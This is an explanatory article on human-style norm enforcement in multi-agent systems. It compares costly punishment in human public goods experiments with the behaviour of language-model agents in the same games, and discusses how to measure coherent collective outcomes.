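# Human-like norm enforcement and coherent collective outcomes in multi-agent systems

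## Norms, sanctions and what counts as a coherent outcome

A multi-agent system is a set of autonomous programs or robots that act in a shared environment, such as trading programs in one market or AI assistants on one social network. Their owners give them different goals, and what benefits one agent often harms the others. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example of marketing agents that compete for attention and may start to post misleading content. Human groups have the same problem, and they limit it with norms and penalties for breaking them. Designers of multi-agent systems have borrowed both, and often copy the way humans punish as well. Whether this is wise depends on what the designer wants from the system and on how to judge whether a group of agents has turned out well.

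### Norms and sanctions

A group has a norm when its members expect each other to follow a rule of behaviour and respond when someone breaks it. In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016) give the example of an office where Alice expects Bob to switch off the heater when he leaves and holds him accountable if he does not.

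Because expectations are easier to ascribe to people than to locate in a program, Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, define norms by group behaviour alone and propose three tests. The members' behaviour must converge. The pattern must depend, now or in the group's past, on the members' power to reward or punish one another. And the system must be able to settle on a different pattern when it is run again under similar conditions. Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape have no norm, because none of them makes the others drink there. High-speed trading firms do put pressure on one another, but their speed isn't a norm either, because every such market ends in the same race towards the fastest possible connection.

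A sanction is any response meant to discourage a violation, from a message of disapproval to removal from the system. Nardin and colleagues also count rewards for compliance as sanctions. In their example of an energy market, a regulator may fine a failing supplier between 1 and 5% of its monthly profit, and a disappointed neighbour may tell others that a partner is unreliable. Costly punishment is a sanction in which the punisher gives up something to reduce the target's payoff.

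Under peer enforcement, agents report or sanction each other. Under institutional enforcement, a designated authority does so under set rules. Real designs often mix the two. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, for example, the agents file the reports and the platform carries out the removals. Some systems need no sanctions because they make the violation impossible, as when a platform blocks a forbidden post before it appears. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) calls this regimented enforcement and contrasts it with regulated enforcement, which lets an agent break the rule and then imposes a consequence, such as suspending its account.

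### Three kinds of artificial agent

Rule-based simulation agents follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, and their norms can be equally explicit. For example, *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) includes a line of code that obliges agent A to pay a fee if it enters a park. Yan and colleagues also code the enforcement, so anyone who reads their program can see what counts as a violation and what follows from it. In their sample program, an agent called alice has three seconds to reach a goal and is fined if it fails, unless it is in an emergency. A second agent, bob, then has two seconds to collect the fine and is removed if it doesn't.

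Reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, can develop enforcement that no one designed. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to deviations with temporary price wars. These price wars served as sanctions, protecting a norm that was bad for customers.

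Language-model agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They receive a text description of their situation and reply with an action. Their norms are usually written as ordinary sentences in the prompt and add to dispositions the model acquired in training. A designer can therefore state a rule such as "do not post toxic content" without defining every term, but what the rule covers depends on how the model interprets the words.

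### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on enforcement, for people and machines alike, comes from the public goods game. Each player keeps tokens or puts them in a shared pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999) used in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, four players receive 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. If a player contributes *g* tokens and the whole group contributes *G*, that player earns

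20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*.

A player who contributes a token gets back only 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6, a gain of 0.6. Each player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, even though the group earns most when everyone contributes everything.

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study of 182 male volunteers from a German university, works through the payoffs. If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32, for a group total of 128. If one player free rides, taking the benefit of the others' contributions without contributing, the pot holds 60 tokens and returns 24 to everyone. The free rider, who also kept 20, earns 44, a gain of 12 over full contribution. The other three earn only 24 each, a combined loss of 24, so the group total falls to 116.

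Fehr and Gächter then added a round of costly punishment. After seeing what each member contributed, a player could assign up to ten punishment points to any other player. Each point took 10% off the target's earnings for that round, and the punisher paid one token for one point, two for two, and 30 for ten. If each of the three contributors assigns the free rider two points, the free rider loses 60% of their 44 tokens and each contributor pays two tokens.

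| Round | Free rider earns | Each contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | – | 32 | 128 |
| One free rides | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| One free rides, the others assign two points each | 17.6 | 22 | 83.6 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | – | 80 |

The punishment costs the group 32.4 tokens, far more than the 12 it lost to free riding. The group recovers that cost only if the punishment leads the free rider to contribute fully in at least three later rounds in which they would otherwise have contributed nothing. People do pay to punish free riders, and contributions rise when they can, but the group may still lose more to punishment than it gains from the higher contributions.

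### Simulating people or making a system work

In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained that researchers were pursuing several agendas, "often left implicit and conflated", which made results hard to compare. One agenda is to describe how people or animals learn alongside each other, and a model succeeds if it agrees with their behaviour. Another is to prescribe how agents ought to learn. For a team of agents under common control, success is then measured by the value the team achieves and the resources it uses.

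Work on enforcement divides in the same way. A designer who simulates people wants behavioural fidelity, meaning that the agents match the distribution and the course of human behaviour. A designer who runs a warehouse or a marketplace wants the system to function, and need not care whether its methods look human. Other work is descriptive and has no human target. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) studies "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule", so a collapse of cooperation is a valid finding for its purpose.

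A multi-agent system can reproduce human norm enforcement without producing a coherent collective outcome. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) note in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* that some cultures of honour require violent retaliation for trivial slights, often with devastating escalation. A historian might simulate two families in such a culture, with an insult leading to repeated reprisals that ruin both. The simulation succeeds if the records show the same course of events. If agents with the same dispositions ran two cranes at a port, one might hand over a container late and the other retaliate with a longer delay. After a day of this no ship would leave, and the system would have failed at its task even though the agents behaved as the simulated families did.

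The divergence also appears in measurements. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight language models on classic experiments, including the public goods game with the numbers given above. A model's contributions counted as human-like only if the 90% confidence interval for their distance from the human figure stayed within 10 percentage points of the endowment. Eight of the eleven models with enough data met this criterion in the first round, but none did in the tenth. People start by contributing about half of their tokens and fall towards 15%, whereas seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start. The contributions of a simple rule-based agent that contributes if others do fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do, while those of a reinforcement learner fell by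 only three points.

Two of the language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, contributed everything in the first round and everything in the last. That is 32 tokens each, the best result the game allows, and it fails the fidelity test at both ends. (All twelve models fit on one consumer graphics card, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems.)

Agents can also match people's results while behaving differently. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, while people in a comparable experiment contributed 18.3. But the people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas every language model tested gave more rewards than punishments. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants contributions, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to predict what people would do if a new rule made punishment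 more expensive.

### Measuring a coherent outcome

"Coherent outcome" has no agreed definition. Sycara (1998), in *Multiagent Systems*, built a survey of the field around "problem-solving coherence", which she ranked among the most critical characteristics of a multi-agent system. Other researchers use "coherence" for how well a single agent's beliefs and goals fit together. As a working definition for enforcement, a collective result is coherent if it serves the group's stated goal, is stable, and does not rest on contradictory verdicts or self-defeating sanctions. This definition doesn't specify who belongs to the group, so a designer has to decide that before measuring anything. For example, Calvano's pricing algorithms do well by this definition if the group is only the sellers, but badly if it includes the buyers.

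Five quantities make the definition measurable: compliance, social welfare, stability, errors against compliant agents, and consistency of verdicts.

Compliance is the share of conduct that follows the norm. In the public goods game, if the norm is to contribute everything, compliance is the fraction of tokens contributed. Richer settings need a judge to decide whether conduct follows the norm. Ye and Steinhardt had a language model score each agent's latest conduct as 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain and 1 for a clear violation, and they counted only the 1s as violations.

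Social welfare is the population's total payoff minus all enforcement costs. It can fall while compliance rises, because compliance only measures whether agents follow a rule, and the rule may be bad. Abbink and colleagues changed the public goods game so that each unit in the pot returned only 0.8 units to the group, which meant that contributing made the group poorer. Groups without punishment soon learned this and contributed an average of 0.7 units per player per round. Groups with punishment contributed 3.4, and their members earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment. Expulsion can also inflate compliance. A mechanism that removes every suspect will soon have no violations to record, but the population will also lose whatever the removed agents produced.

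An outcome is stable if it lasts over many rounds and survives a disturbance. One way to measure stability is to plant a committed minority that refuses to follow an established convention, and to see how large the minority must be before everyone else switches. In human experiments, the threshold was between 21 and 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate it for seven of his models, of which two switched at 20% and five held out until 30% or more. A high threshold is desirable only if the convention is worth keeping. Anagnou and Salge cite Boyd and Richerson's 1992 finding that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences.

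Errors against compliant agents need to be counted separately because they may not affect the group's total reward. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents compete for the votes of a fixed number of users. When a false report removes an honest agent, its rivals can win the votes it would have received, so the total reward may stay the same. The researchers therefore tracked removals of compliant and violating agents separately. When a single report was enough to remove any agent, compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators in two of three simulated environments. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an experiment with a simulated society of AI agents, also includes sanctions of innocent agents among the harms it tracks.

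Verdicts are consistent when the same conduct in the same circumstances draws the same judgement. Ye and Steinhardt checked their judge against a more expensive one, and the two agreed on 81 to 89% of agents. Whether the rest counted as violators depended on the judge. Equal treatment does not require equal penalties, though. In Nardin and colleagues' energy market, when a neighbour's solar panel fails, her partners may let the matter go because she has been conscientious in the past.

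A worse kind of inconsistency arises when a group punishes both violations and those who punish them. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues with language-model agents prompted to be highly bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated. They also punished agents that had punished cheating, apparently because they judged such punishment disorderly, which left no safe way to uphold the rule.

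Improving one of these measures can worsen another. If a platform requires less evidence to remove an agent, it catches more violators but also expels more compliant agents. A judge that acquits everyone would be perfectly consistent and would never punish a compliant agent, so these two measures mean little without a count of the violations that went unpunished.

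## Whom people punish, and what it does to the group

The human pattern that designers copy comes largely from experiments that Fehr and Gächter ran in early 1996 with 112 students in Zurich. The students played the public goods game for ten rounds with the punishment stage described above and ten without it. Forty of them stayed in fixed groups of four, while a computer reshuffled the other 72 into new groups every round. Even in the fixed groups, nobody could build a reputation, because the screen listed the other members' contributions in random order. Standard economic theory predicts that players who care only about money will contribute nothing in any of these conditions. Such players never pay to punish, so nobody has a reason to fear punishment.

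The students behaved very differently. Contributions in the table are out of 20 tokens, and the last two rows compare group earnings with and without the option to punish.

| | Fixed groups | Changing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Average contribution with punishment | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Last-round contribution without punishment | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Last-round contribution with punishment | 18.2 | 12.3 |
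| Effect of punishment on earnings, first round | about −40% | about −40% |
| Effect of punishment on earnings, last round | about +20% | about +10% |

Punishment lowered earnings at first because people punished a lot in the early rounds, when contributions in the game without punishment had not yet collapsed. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, but groups with changing members did so only in the last two rounds. If the game with changing groups had stopped after five rounds, punishment would have raised contributions but lowered earnings.

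High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it. In a fixed group, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which removed about two thirds of that person's earnings for the round. Each token below the average drew about 0.4 points in fixed groups and 0.24 in changing groups. In the fixed groups, the level of the average made no significant difference, so members enforced whatever standard their group had reached, and someone who fell five tokens short drew about the same punishment whether the others gave 10 or 18.

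Punishment also changed behaviour quickly. In fixed groups, members who had held something back were punished 125 times. After 89% of those punishments, the target gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Even the threat of punishment had an effect, as contributions jumped in the first round in which players could punish and fell as soon as the experimenters removed the option.

To test whether players punished in order to improve the behaviour of people they could meet again, Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which no two participants met twice. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary changing groups, and people punished even in the final round. Carpenter (2009) replicated the main results, finding that players punished shirkers in the last round too and that cooperation did not decay. Such punishment is usually called altruistic, a term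 that goes back to *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002).

### When cooperators are the target

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, adapted the 2002 design for 1,120 students in sixteen participant pools. Group membership was fixed, and punishers paid one token for every three they deducted from a target. The pools differed little in how they punished people who gave less than the punisher, but widely in antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who gave as much or more. Boston and Melbourne had very little antisocial punishment, and Muscat and Athens had the most. In some pools, it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

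The table shows average contributions in seven of the pools. The last column is the change in contributions multiplied by 0.6, the group's net gain from each token in the pot.

| Pool | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Change in earnings per member and round, before the cost of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +5.2 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +5.5 |
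| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +3.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +1.2 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.4 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 |

Punishment can only lower these figures, since each deduction point destroys four tokens. Groups in Muscat, Riyadh and Athens therefore earned less with the option to punish than without it. In Boston, the gain from higher contributions could offset some punishment, but an average of 1.3 deduction points per member per round would have cancelled it.

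The option to punish raised contributions in eleven of the sixteen pools and made no significant difference in the other five. The more antisocial punishment a pool had, the less its members contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90) and the less free riders increased their contributions after being punished (−0.87). One explanation is that people who expect punishment for giving a lot have little reason to give more after being punished for giving little.

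Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This is only a correlation across sixteen groups of students, but it suggests that there may not be a single human pattern of punishment to copy. Herrmann and colleagues point out that earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment raised cooperation. That result describes the places studied and may not hold elsewhere.

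### When the target can hit back

In all these experiments, players never learned who had punished them, so they could not retaliate. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage in which punished players could pay to punish back. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. The groups earned less than groups without punishment, where most people free rode.

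*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004, working-paper version) covers 36 students in changing groups. In the last round, they contributed 1.8 tokens when nobody could punish and 3.1 when both punishment and counter-punishment were possible. In a control session without counter-punishment, the figure was 9.3. Few exchanges escalated. Over half of the retaliations returned exactly as many points as the retaliator had received, and only 13% returned more. Most of the harm to contributions came from the threat of retaliation, which deterred people from punishing. They used only 136 of 1,080 opportunities to punish.

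In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues tested whether punishers end up better off. They paired 104 participants from the Boston area in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 units in one version of the game and 3 in the other. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. In the treatments with punishment, a player could instead pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

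When punishment was available, cooperation rose from 21% to 52% of decisions in the version with the smaller benefit, and from 43% to 60% in the other. Average earnings did not change significantly in either, because punishment removed about as much as the extra cooperation added. With the smaller benefit, each act of cooperation adds 1 unit to the pair's total and each punishment removes 5. The average decision was therefore worth 0.21 units to the pair without punishment. With punishment, cooperation contributed 0.52 units per decision, but punishment made up 7.6% of decisions and removed 0.38, leaving 0.14. With the larger benefit, the average decision was worth 0.86 units without punishment and 0.90 with it.

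Individuals who punished more earned less, and in the version with the smaller benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished. High earners might have met nicer partners, so Dreber and colleagues looked at what players did immediately after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, whereas low earners tended to punish. This result depends partly on the design, because punishing used up a player's turn, unlike in the public goods game.

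In a longer game, the gains from punishment might still exceed its costs, as they began to in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. But Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, when players can choose from many punishment strategies.

### Bystanders

Many violations have no single victim with a strong reason to respond, so norms often depend on third-party punishment, which is punishment by people the violation did not harm. Researchers in Zurich measured it with a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, receives 100 points and decides how many to give to a second player, who has none. A third player watches with 50 points and can spend them to punish the dictator, who loses three points for each point spent.

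About 60% of these bystanders punished dictators who gave less than half. A dictator who gave nothing lost 42 points on average and kept 58, which is more than the 50 left after an equal split. In a further experiment that compared bystanders directly with victims, victims took away 13.6 points for every ten that a dictator withheld, and bystanders took away 6.2. Withholding points therefore left a dictator worse off when the victim could punish, but better off when only a single bystander could. The three players as a group lost either way, because sharing in this game only moves points around, while each point that a bystander spends on punishment leaves the group four points poorer.

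Bystanders also care about the circumstances of a violation. In a prisoner's dilemma, 46% of them punished a player who had defected against a cooperator, but only 21% punished a player who had defected against another defector. The average penalty for exploiting a cooperator was 10.05 points, almost exactly the 10 points the defector had gained.

### Why people punish

People in a public goods game might punish a free rider out of anger, to reduce the free rider's earnings advantage, to get the free rider to contribute more, or to end up with more than the others. All of these motives predict the same punishment, so experimenters need situations in which the predictions differ to tell the motives apart.

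People punish strangers they will never meet again, and they punish in the last round of a game, so deterrence cannot be their only motive. In the experiment reported in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, people paid to punish even though nobody would observe the punishment until the session ended. The experimenters took this as evidence that people enjoy punishing.

Fehr and Gächter attribute punishment to anger. They asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 francs. On a scale from 1 to 7, average anger was 5.7 when the others had given between 14 and 18 francs, and 3.8 when they had given between 3 and 7. Anger, like punishment, increased as the member's contribution fell further below the others'. But these people only imagined their feelings and punished nobody, so their answers do not establish that anger causes punishment.

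People may also punish to level payoffs, as fining a free rider does in the public goods game. The Zurich bystanders provide a better test of this motive. After two players had defected against each other, each had 25 points and the bystander had 40. A bystander who punished one of them gave up one point and took three from the target, which widened the gap, yet a fifth of the bystanders did it. A dislike of selfish people would explain that choice, but it would also lead victims and bystanders to punish the same selfish act equally hard. Victims punish about twice as hard, so neither motive is enough by itself to explain the punishment.

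Retaliation explains a good part of antisocial punishment. In Herrmann and colleagues' data, people who had received more punishment in one round gave more antisocial punishment in the next. The link was strong in seven pools, weak in two and not significant in the other seven. Players did not know who had punished them, so they had to guess. Some of Fehr and Gächter's participants assumed that the high contributors were responsible and retaliated against them, perhaps punishing people who had not punished them.

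Status is the hardest motive to isolate. A deduction point costs the target more than the punisher, so a competitive player can gain an advantage over anyone by punishing them. Dreber and colleagues suggest that costly punishment evolved to establish dominance, but their game measured earnings, not rank. Herrmann and colleagues also consider resentment of do-gooders, but in most participant pools antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose. If resentment were the main motive, the most generous members should have been punished most. The pattern fits better with punishers who wanted everyone to give more, including people who already gave more than they did.

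### The dispute over strong reciprocity

The punishment experiments became the main evidence for strong reciprocity, the theory that many people cooperate if others do and will sacrifice something to punish those who don't, even when they have nothing to gain from it later. The rival theory, weak reciprocity, explains cooperation by the benefits of long relationships and by responses to free riders that require little sacrifice, such as ending the relationship.

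Guala (2012) argued in *Reciprocity, weak or strong?* that punishment experiments do not explain cooperation outside the laboratory. He found no evidence that costly punishment enforces cooperation in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists study. According to historians, people outside the laboratory typically rely on institutions that coordinate punishment and make it less burdensome. Among the Tsimane, horticulturalists in Bolivia, most conflicts are between close kin and regular partners, who generally prefer reconciliation to revenge. When people with few shared interests let each other down, they more often walk away than punish.

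Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replied that field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably matters in the field too. One difficulty is that when the threat of punishment works, there is little punishment to observe. By the last round, most members of Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups contributed everything, and someone observing only that round would have seen hardly any fines.

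Fehr and Gächter had themselves offered examples from outside the laboratory. During the American fuel shortage of 1979, drivers fought people who jumped the queue at petrol stations, and one queue-jumper was shot dead. This was unorganised, costly punishment of strangers. In the British miners' strike of 1984, communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. That case fits Guala's account at least as well, because whole communities excluded the strike-breakers and each member gave up little. *Reciprocity and uncertainty* (2012), another commentary, supports Guala with evidence that even in the laboratory, people punish less when they are unsure what others did or intended.

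In his response, *Strong reciprocity is real*, Guala (2012) accepted that the motives exist but maintained that nobody had shown them to be effective outside the laboratory. The experiments above support both points. People punish even when they gain nothing from it, but the benefit to the group is fragile. In Nikiforakis's experiment, allowing retaliation was enough to destroy it. The theory also seems to combine two separate dispositions, conditional cooperation and willingness to punish. When researchers sorted participants by whether they cooperate if others do, conditional cooperators and free riders punished almost identically.

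This dispute matters for simulations of people because agents that fine each other may accurately reproduce a laboratory session but misrepresent life in a village, where people would be more likely to reconcile or leave.

### What a copied agent would inherit

An agent that a designer fits to these human data would acquire much more than a dislike of free riders. (Language models learn from text and need separate tests.)

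An agent that punished as people do would judge others against the group's current behaviour, as members of Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups did. If warehouse robots were meant to inspect every shelf but most skipped half, such an agent would tolerate a robot that skipped half and might even punish one that inspected every shelf.

People punish others in the last round of a game and punish strangers they will never meet again. An agent that copied this behavior would spend resources on punishment even when it could have no effect. For example, it might fine a program whose owner is about to shut it down.

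How often an artificial agent punished cooperators would depend on whose behaviour the designer copied. Agents fitted to the Boston students would mostly leave high contributors alone, while agents fitted to the Athens students would often punish them. Agents fitted to pooled data from all sixteen cities would not match the behaviour in any one city.

A human-like agent that was punished would retaliate. If it could not identify its punisher, it might target the most likely suspect, usually a cooperator. Revealing the punisher would prevent wrong guesses, but it would also expose enforcers to the threat of retaliation that deterred cooperators from punishing in Nikiforakis's experiment.

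If agents enforced norms as people do, their penalties would depend on who was judging. Victims in the Zurich experiments punished the same selfish act about twice as hard as bystanders did, so two copies of an agent could impose different penalties for the same conduct if one was the victim and the other a bystander. This would fail the test of consistent verdicts even if both had the facts right.

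Finally, human-like punishment would do most of its harm early. Fehr and Gächter's groups lost about 40% of their earnings in the first round and needed several more rounds before punishment began to raise earnings. If the operator restarts the agents or replaces their partners every few rounds, the system may repeatedly incur the early losses without ever reaching the rounds in which people recovered them.

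## What language-model agents do with the same power to punish

Developers train general-purpose language models on text that describes many people punishing one another and probably includes reports of the public goods experiments, though they do not fit the models to records of human punishment. Several researchers have therefore given language-model agents the same game to see whether the human pattern appears.

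One of these tests is part of SILICA, the benchmark Bin Tareaf used to compare twelve small open-weight models with people. SILICA covers five classic experiments and 9,115 runs. Before the first run, Bin Tareaf published the human figures and how close a model had to come to them to count as a match. In the public goods game without punishment, most models behaved like people at the start, but none did by the end. In a second version, each agent could spend up to ten tokens per round on punishing each of the others, and every token spent took three from the target.

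People contribute more when they can punish each other. Bin Tareaf could compare the game with and without punishment for nine models, and in four of them final-round contributions were lower with it, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment, or more than ten of the 20 tokens. The median model bought punishment in 97% of its runs, and median spending was 2.5 tokens per agent per round. Each token spent removes three from the agent being punished, so this spending costs the group 10 tokens per agent per round, nearly as much as the 12 it gains from full contribution compared with none.

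The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between spending on punishment and the change in final contributions was −0.84. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never bought any punishment, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of these agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because it compares models and does not show how individual agents change their contributions after a fine. If a model's contributions fall for some other reason, its agents might also punish more because they meet more low contributors.

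Part of the gap between models and people arises because most of the models had little room to increase their contributions. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups gave 15 more tokens in the last round with punishment than without it, which was possible only because they gave so little without it. Eight of Bin Tareaf's eleven models already contributed more than three quarters of their tokens in the last round without punishment. Only Qwen3-32B, which ended at zero, could have increased its contribution by 15. The lack of a similar rise is therefore weak evidence that the models differ from people, but limited room to rise cannot explain a fall of ten tokens.

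### Whom the models punish

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) also recorded who was punished. The agents played by the rules of Herrmann and colleagues' experiment. They ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from a single developer. The sizes ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The targeting slope in the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means high contributors received more. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

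| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, first round | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
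| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Final contributions fell slightly at every model size, whereas in the human data that Teo uses for comparison they rose from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. At three of the six sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low contributors. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people usually do.

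The targets at those three sizes resemble those of antisocial punishment in Muscat or Athens, but the cause seems different. Human antisocial punishment is often retaliation, but Teo found almost no link between receiving punishment and giving it. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the agents singled out high contributors in the first round, when there was nothing yet to retaliate for. Teo suggests that these agents punish whoever stands out most. The 7-billion model does not fit this account, because it began by punishing low contributors and switched to high contributors only later.

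The agents may also have failed to retaliate simply because they didn't know they had been punished. The prompt that Teo prints for the punishment decision lists what everyone contributed in the current round but doesn't mention earlier punishment. An agent that sees only this prompt could not retaliate even if it were disposed to. Herrmann and colleagues' students, by contrast, knew how much punishment they had received. The first-round targeting is therefore better evidence than the near-zero correlations that the cause is different.

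Teo treats the slopes as provisional because they change sign between sizes and shift considerably when the wording changes. The agents may also have punished more than the data show, because they replied in free text and the program that extracted the numbers recorded a zero when it failed.

Agents in a larger experiment were also poor at picking out free riders. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, ran Fehr and Gächter's game with four language models, across 268 combinations of model and wording. Agents that were contributing at least their group's average received 52% of all punishments, about the same share as they would if targets were chosen at random in a group split evenly around its average. Agents that had just been punished contributed no more in the next round than agents that had not, whereas Fehr and Gächter's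 free riders usually gave more after being punished.

Liu and colleagues then added a sentence to every agent's profile that described it as willing to spend to make a point, even at a cost to itself. Punishments rose from 6.7 to 22.3 per game. The average contribution rose by 1.45 tokens, but the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points. A sentence about contributing what one expects others to contribute raised that share by 12 percentage points and the average contribution by about one token, while punishments fell by more than half. Every game in this experiment allowed punishment, so the experiment cannot show how having the option to punish affects contributions.

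### Playing from a script

Teo's wider explanation of how these models play draws on level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. The standard example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33, and someone who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. People's choices were spread across several steps, whereas each Qwen model's choices were concentrated on one or two numbers.

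Teo hypothesizes that a language model retrieves a level of play that its training has linked to a type of game, then keeps to that level regardless of what happens during play. Teo reports the punishment results separately from this hypothesis, but it would help explain them, since an agent that never revises its play cannot learn from a fine.

The evidence that the models follow a script comes mainly from the game without punishment. The students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose slightly at every size. The 32-billion-parameter model did respond to the type of game, contributing between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. A player who works out the consequences would see that nobody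 can respond after the last round, and people do tend to contribute less then.

Flat contributions are weaker evidence that agents follow a script than they seem. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others contributed on average, it gave about half a token more for each extra token in that average, close to what people who cooperate conditionally do. If four copies of such an agent start at similar levels and adjust to each other, their contributions can stay level without any script. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that when copies of one model fill every seat, an agent that adapts can produce the same record as one that follows a fixed rule. A better test is to change something that should, or should not, affect behaviour and check whether it does.

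Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, and people tend to reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, a responder who rejected received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer and accepting any higher one earned the most. Only one of the twelve models, a small one trained to reason step by step, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even an offer of 10 when rejecting would have given it 40. Qwen3-32B began to reject low offers in the altered version but accepted offers of 33 and 37, as if applying the usual human threshold.

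A similar change to the repeated prisoner's dilemma made cooperation the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated through the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the final round is familiar from the usual game, but here it only lost points.

Bin Tareaf also reordered the options, which should make no difference to an agent working out its payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Most models were less sensitive than these two. Rearranging the information without altering its content changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while altering the content, such as with a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111.

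In a game where 24 agents had to agree on a name from a list of ten, several models agreed at once, always on the first name, which looked like retrieval. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, those models still agreed on a single name but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. They shared a preference for certain names but also had to negotiate, which the common list order had hidden.

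The only test that involved punishment is Teo's relabelling experiment, which kept the payoffs the same and called the sanction a deduction, a fee, points or punishment. Teo found no consistent effect of harsher words and concluded that the economic cost of the sanction lowers contributions. This conclusion goes further than the data support, because an agent that responded only to payoffs would have behaved the same under all four labels. At 14 billion parameters, final contributions ranged from 5.92 tokens with "points" to 10.70 with "punishment", a difference more than twice as large as the effect of punishment in the table above. That table uses the "deduction" label. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model would have shown a small rise in contributions instead of a fall of two tokens.

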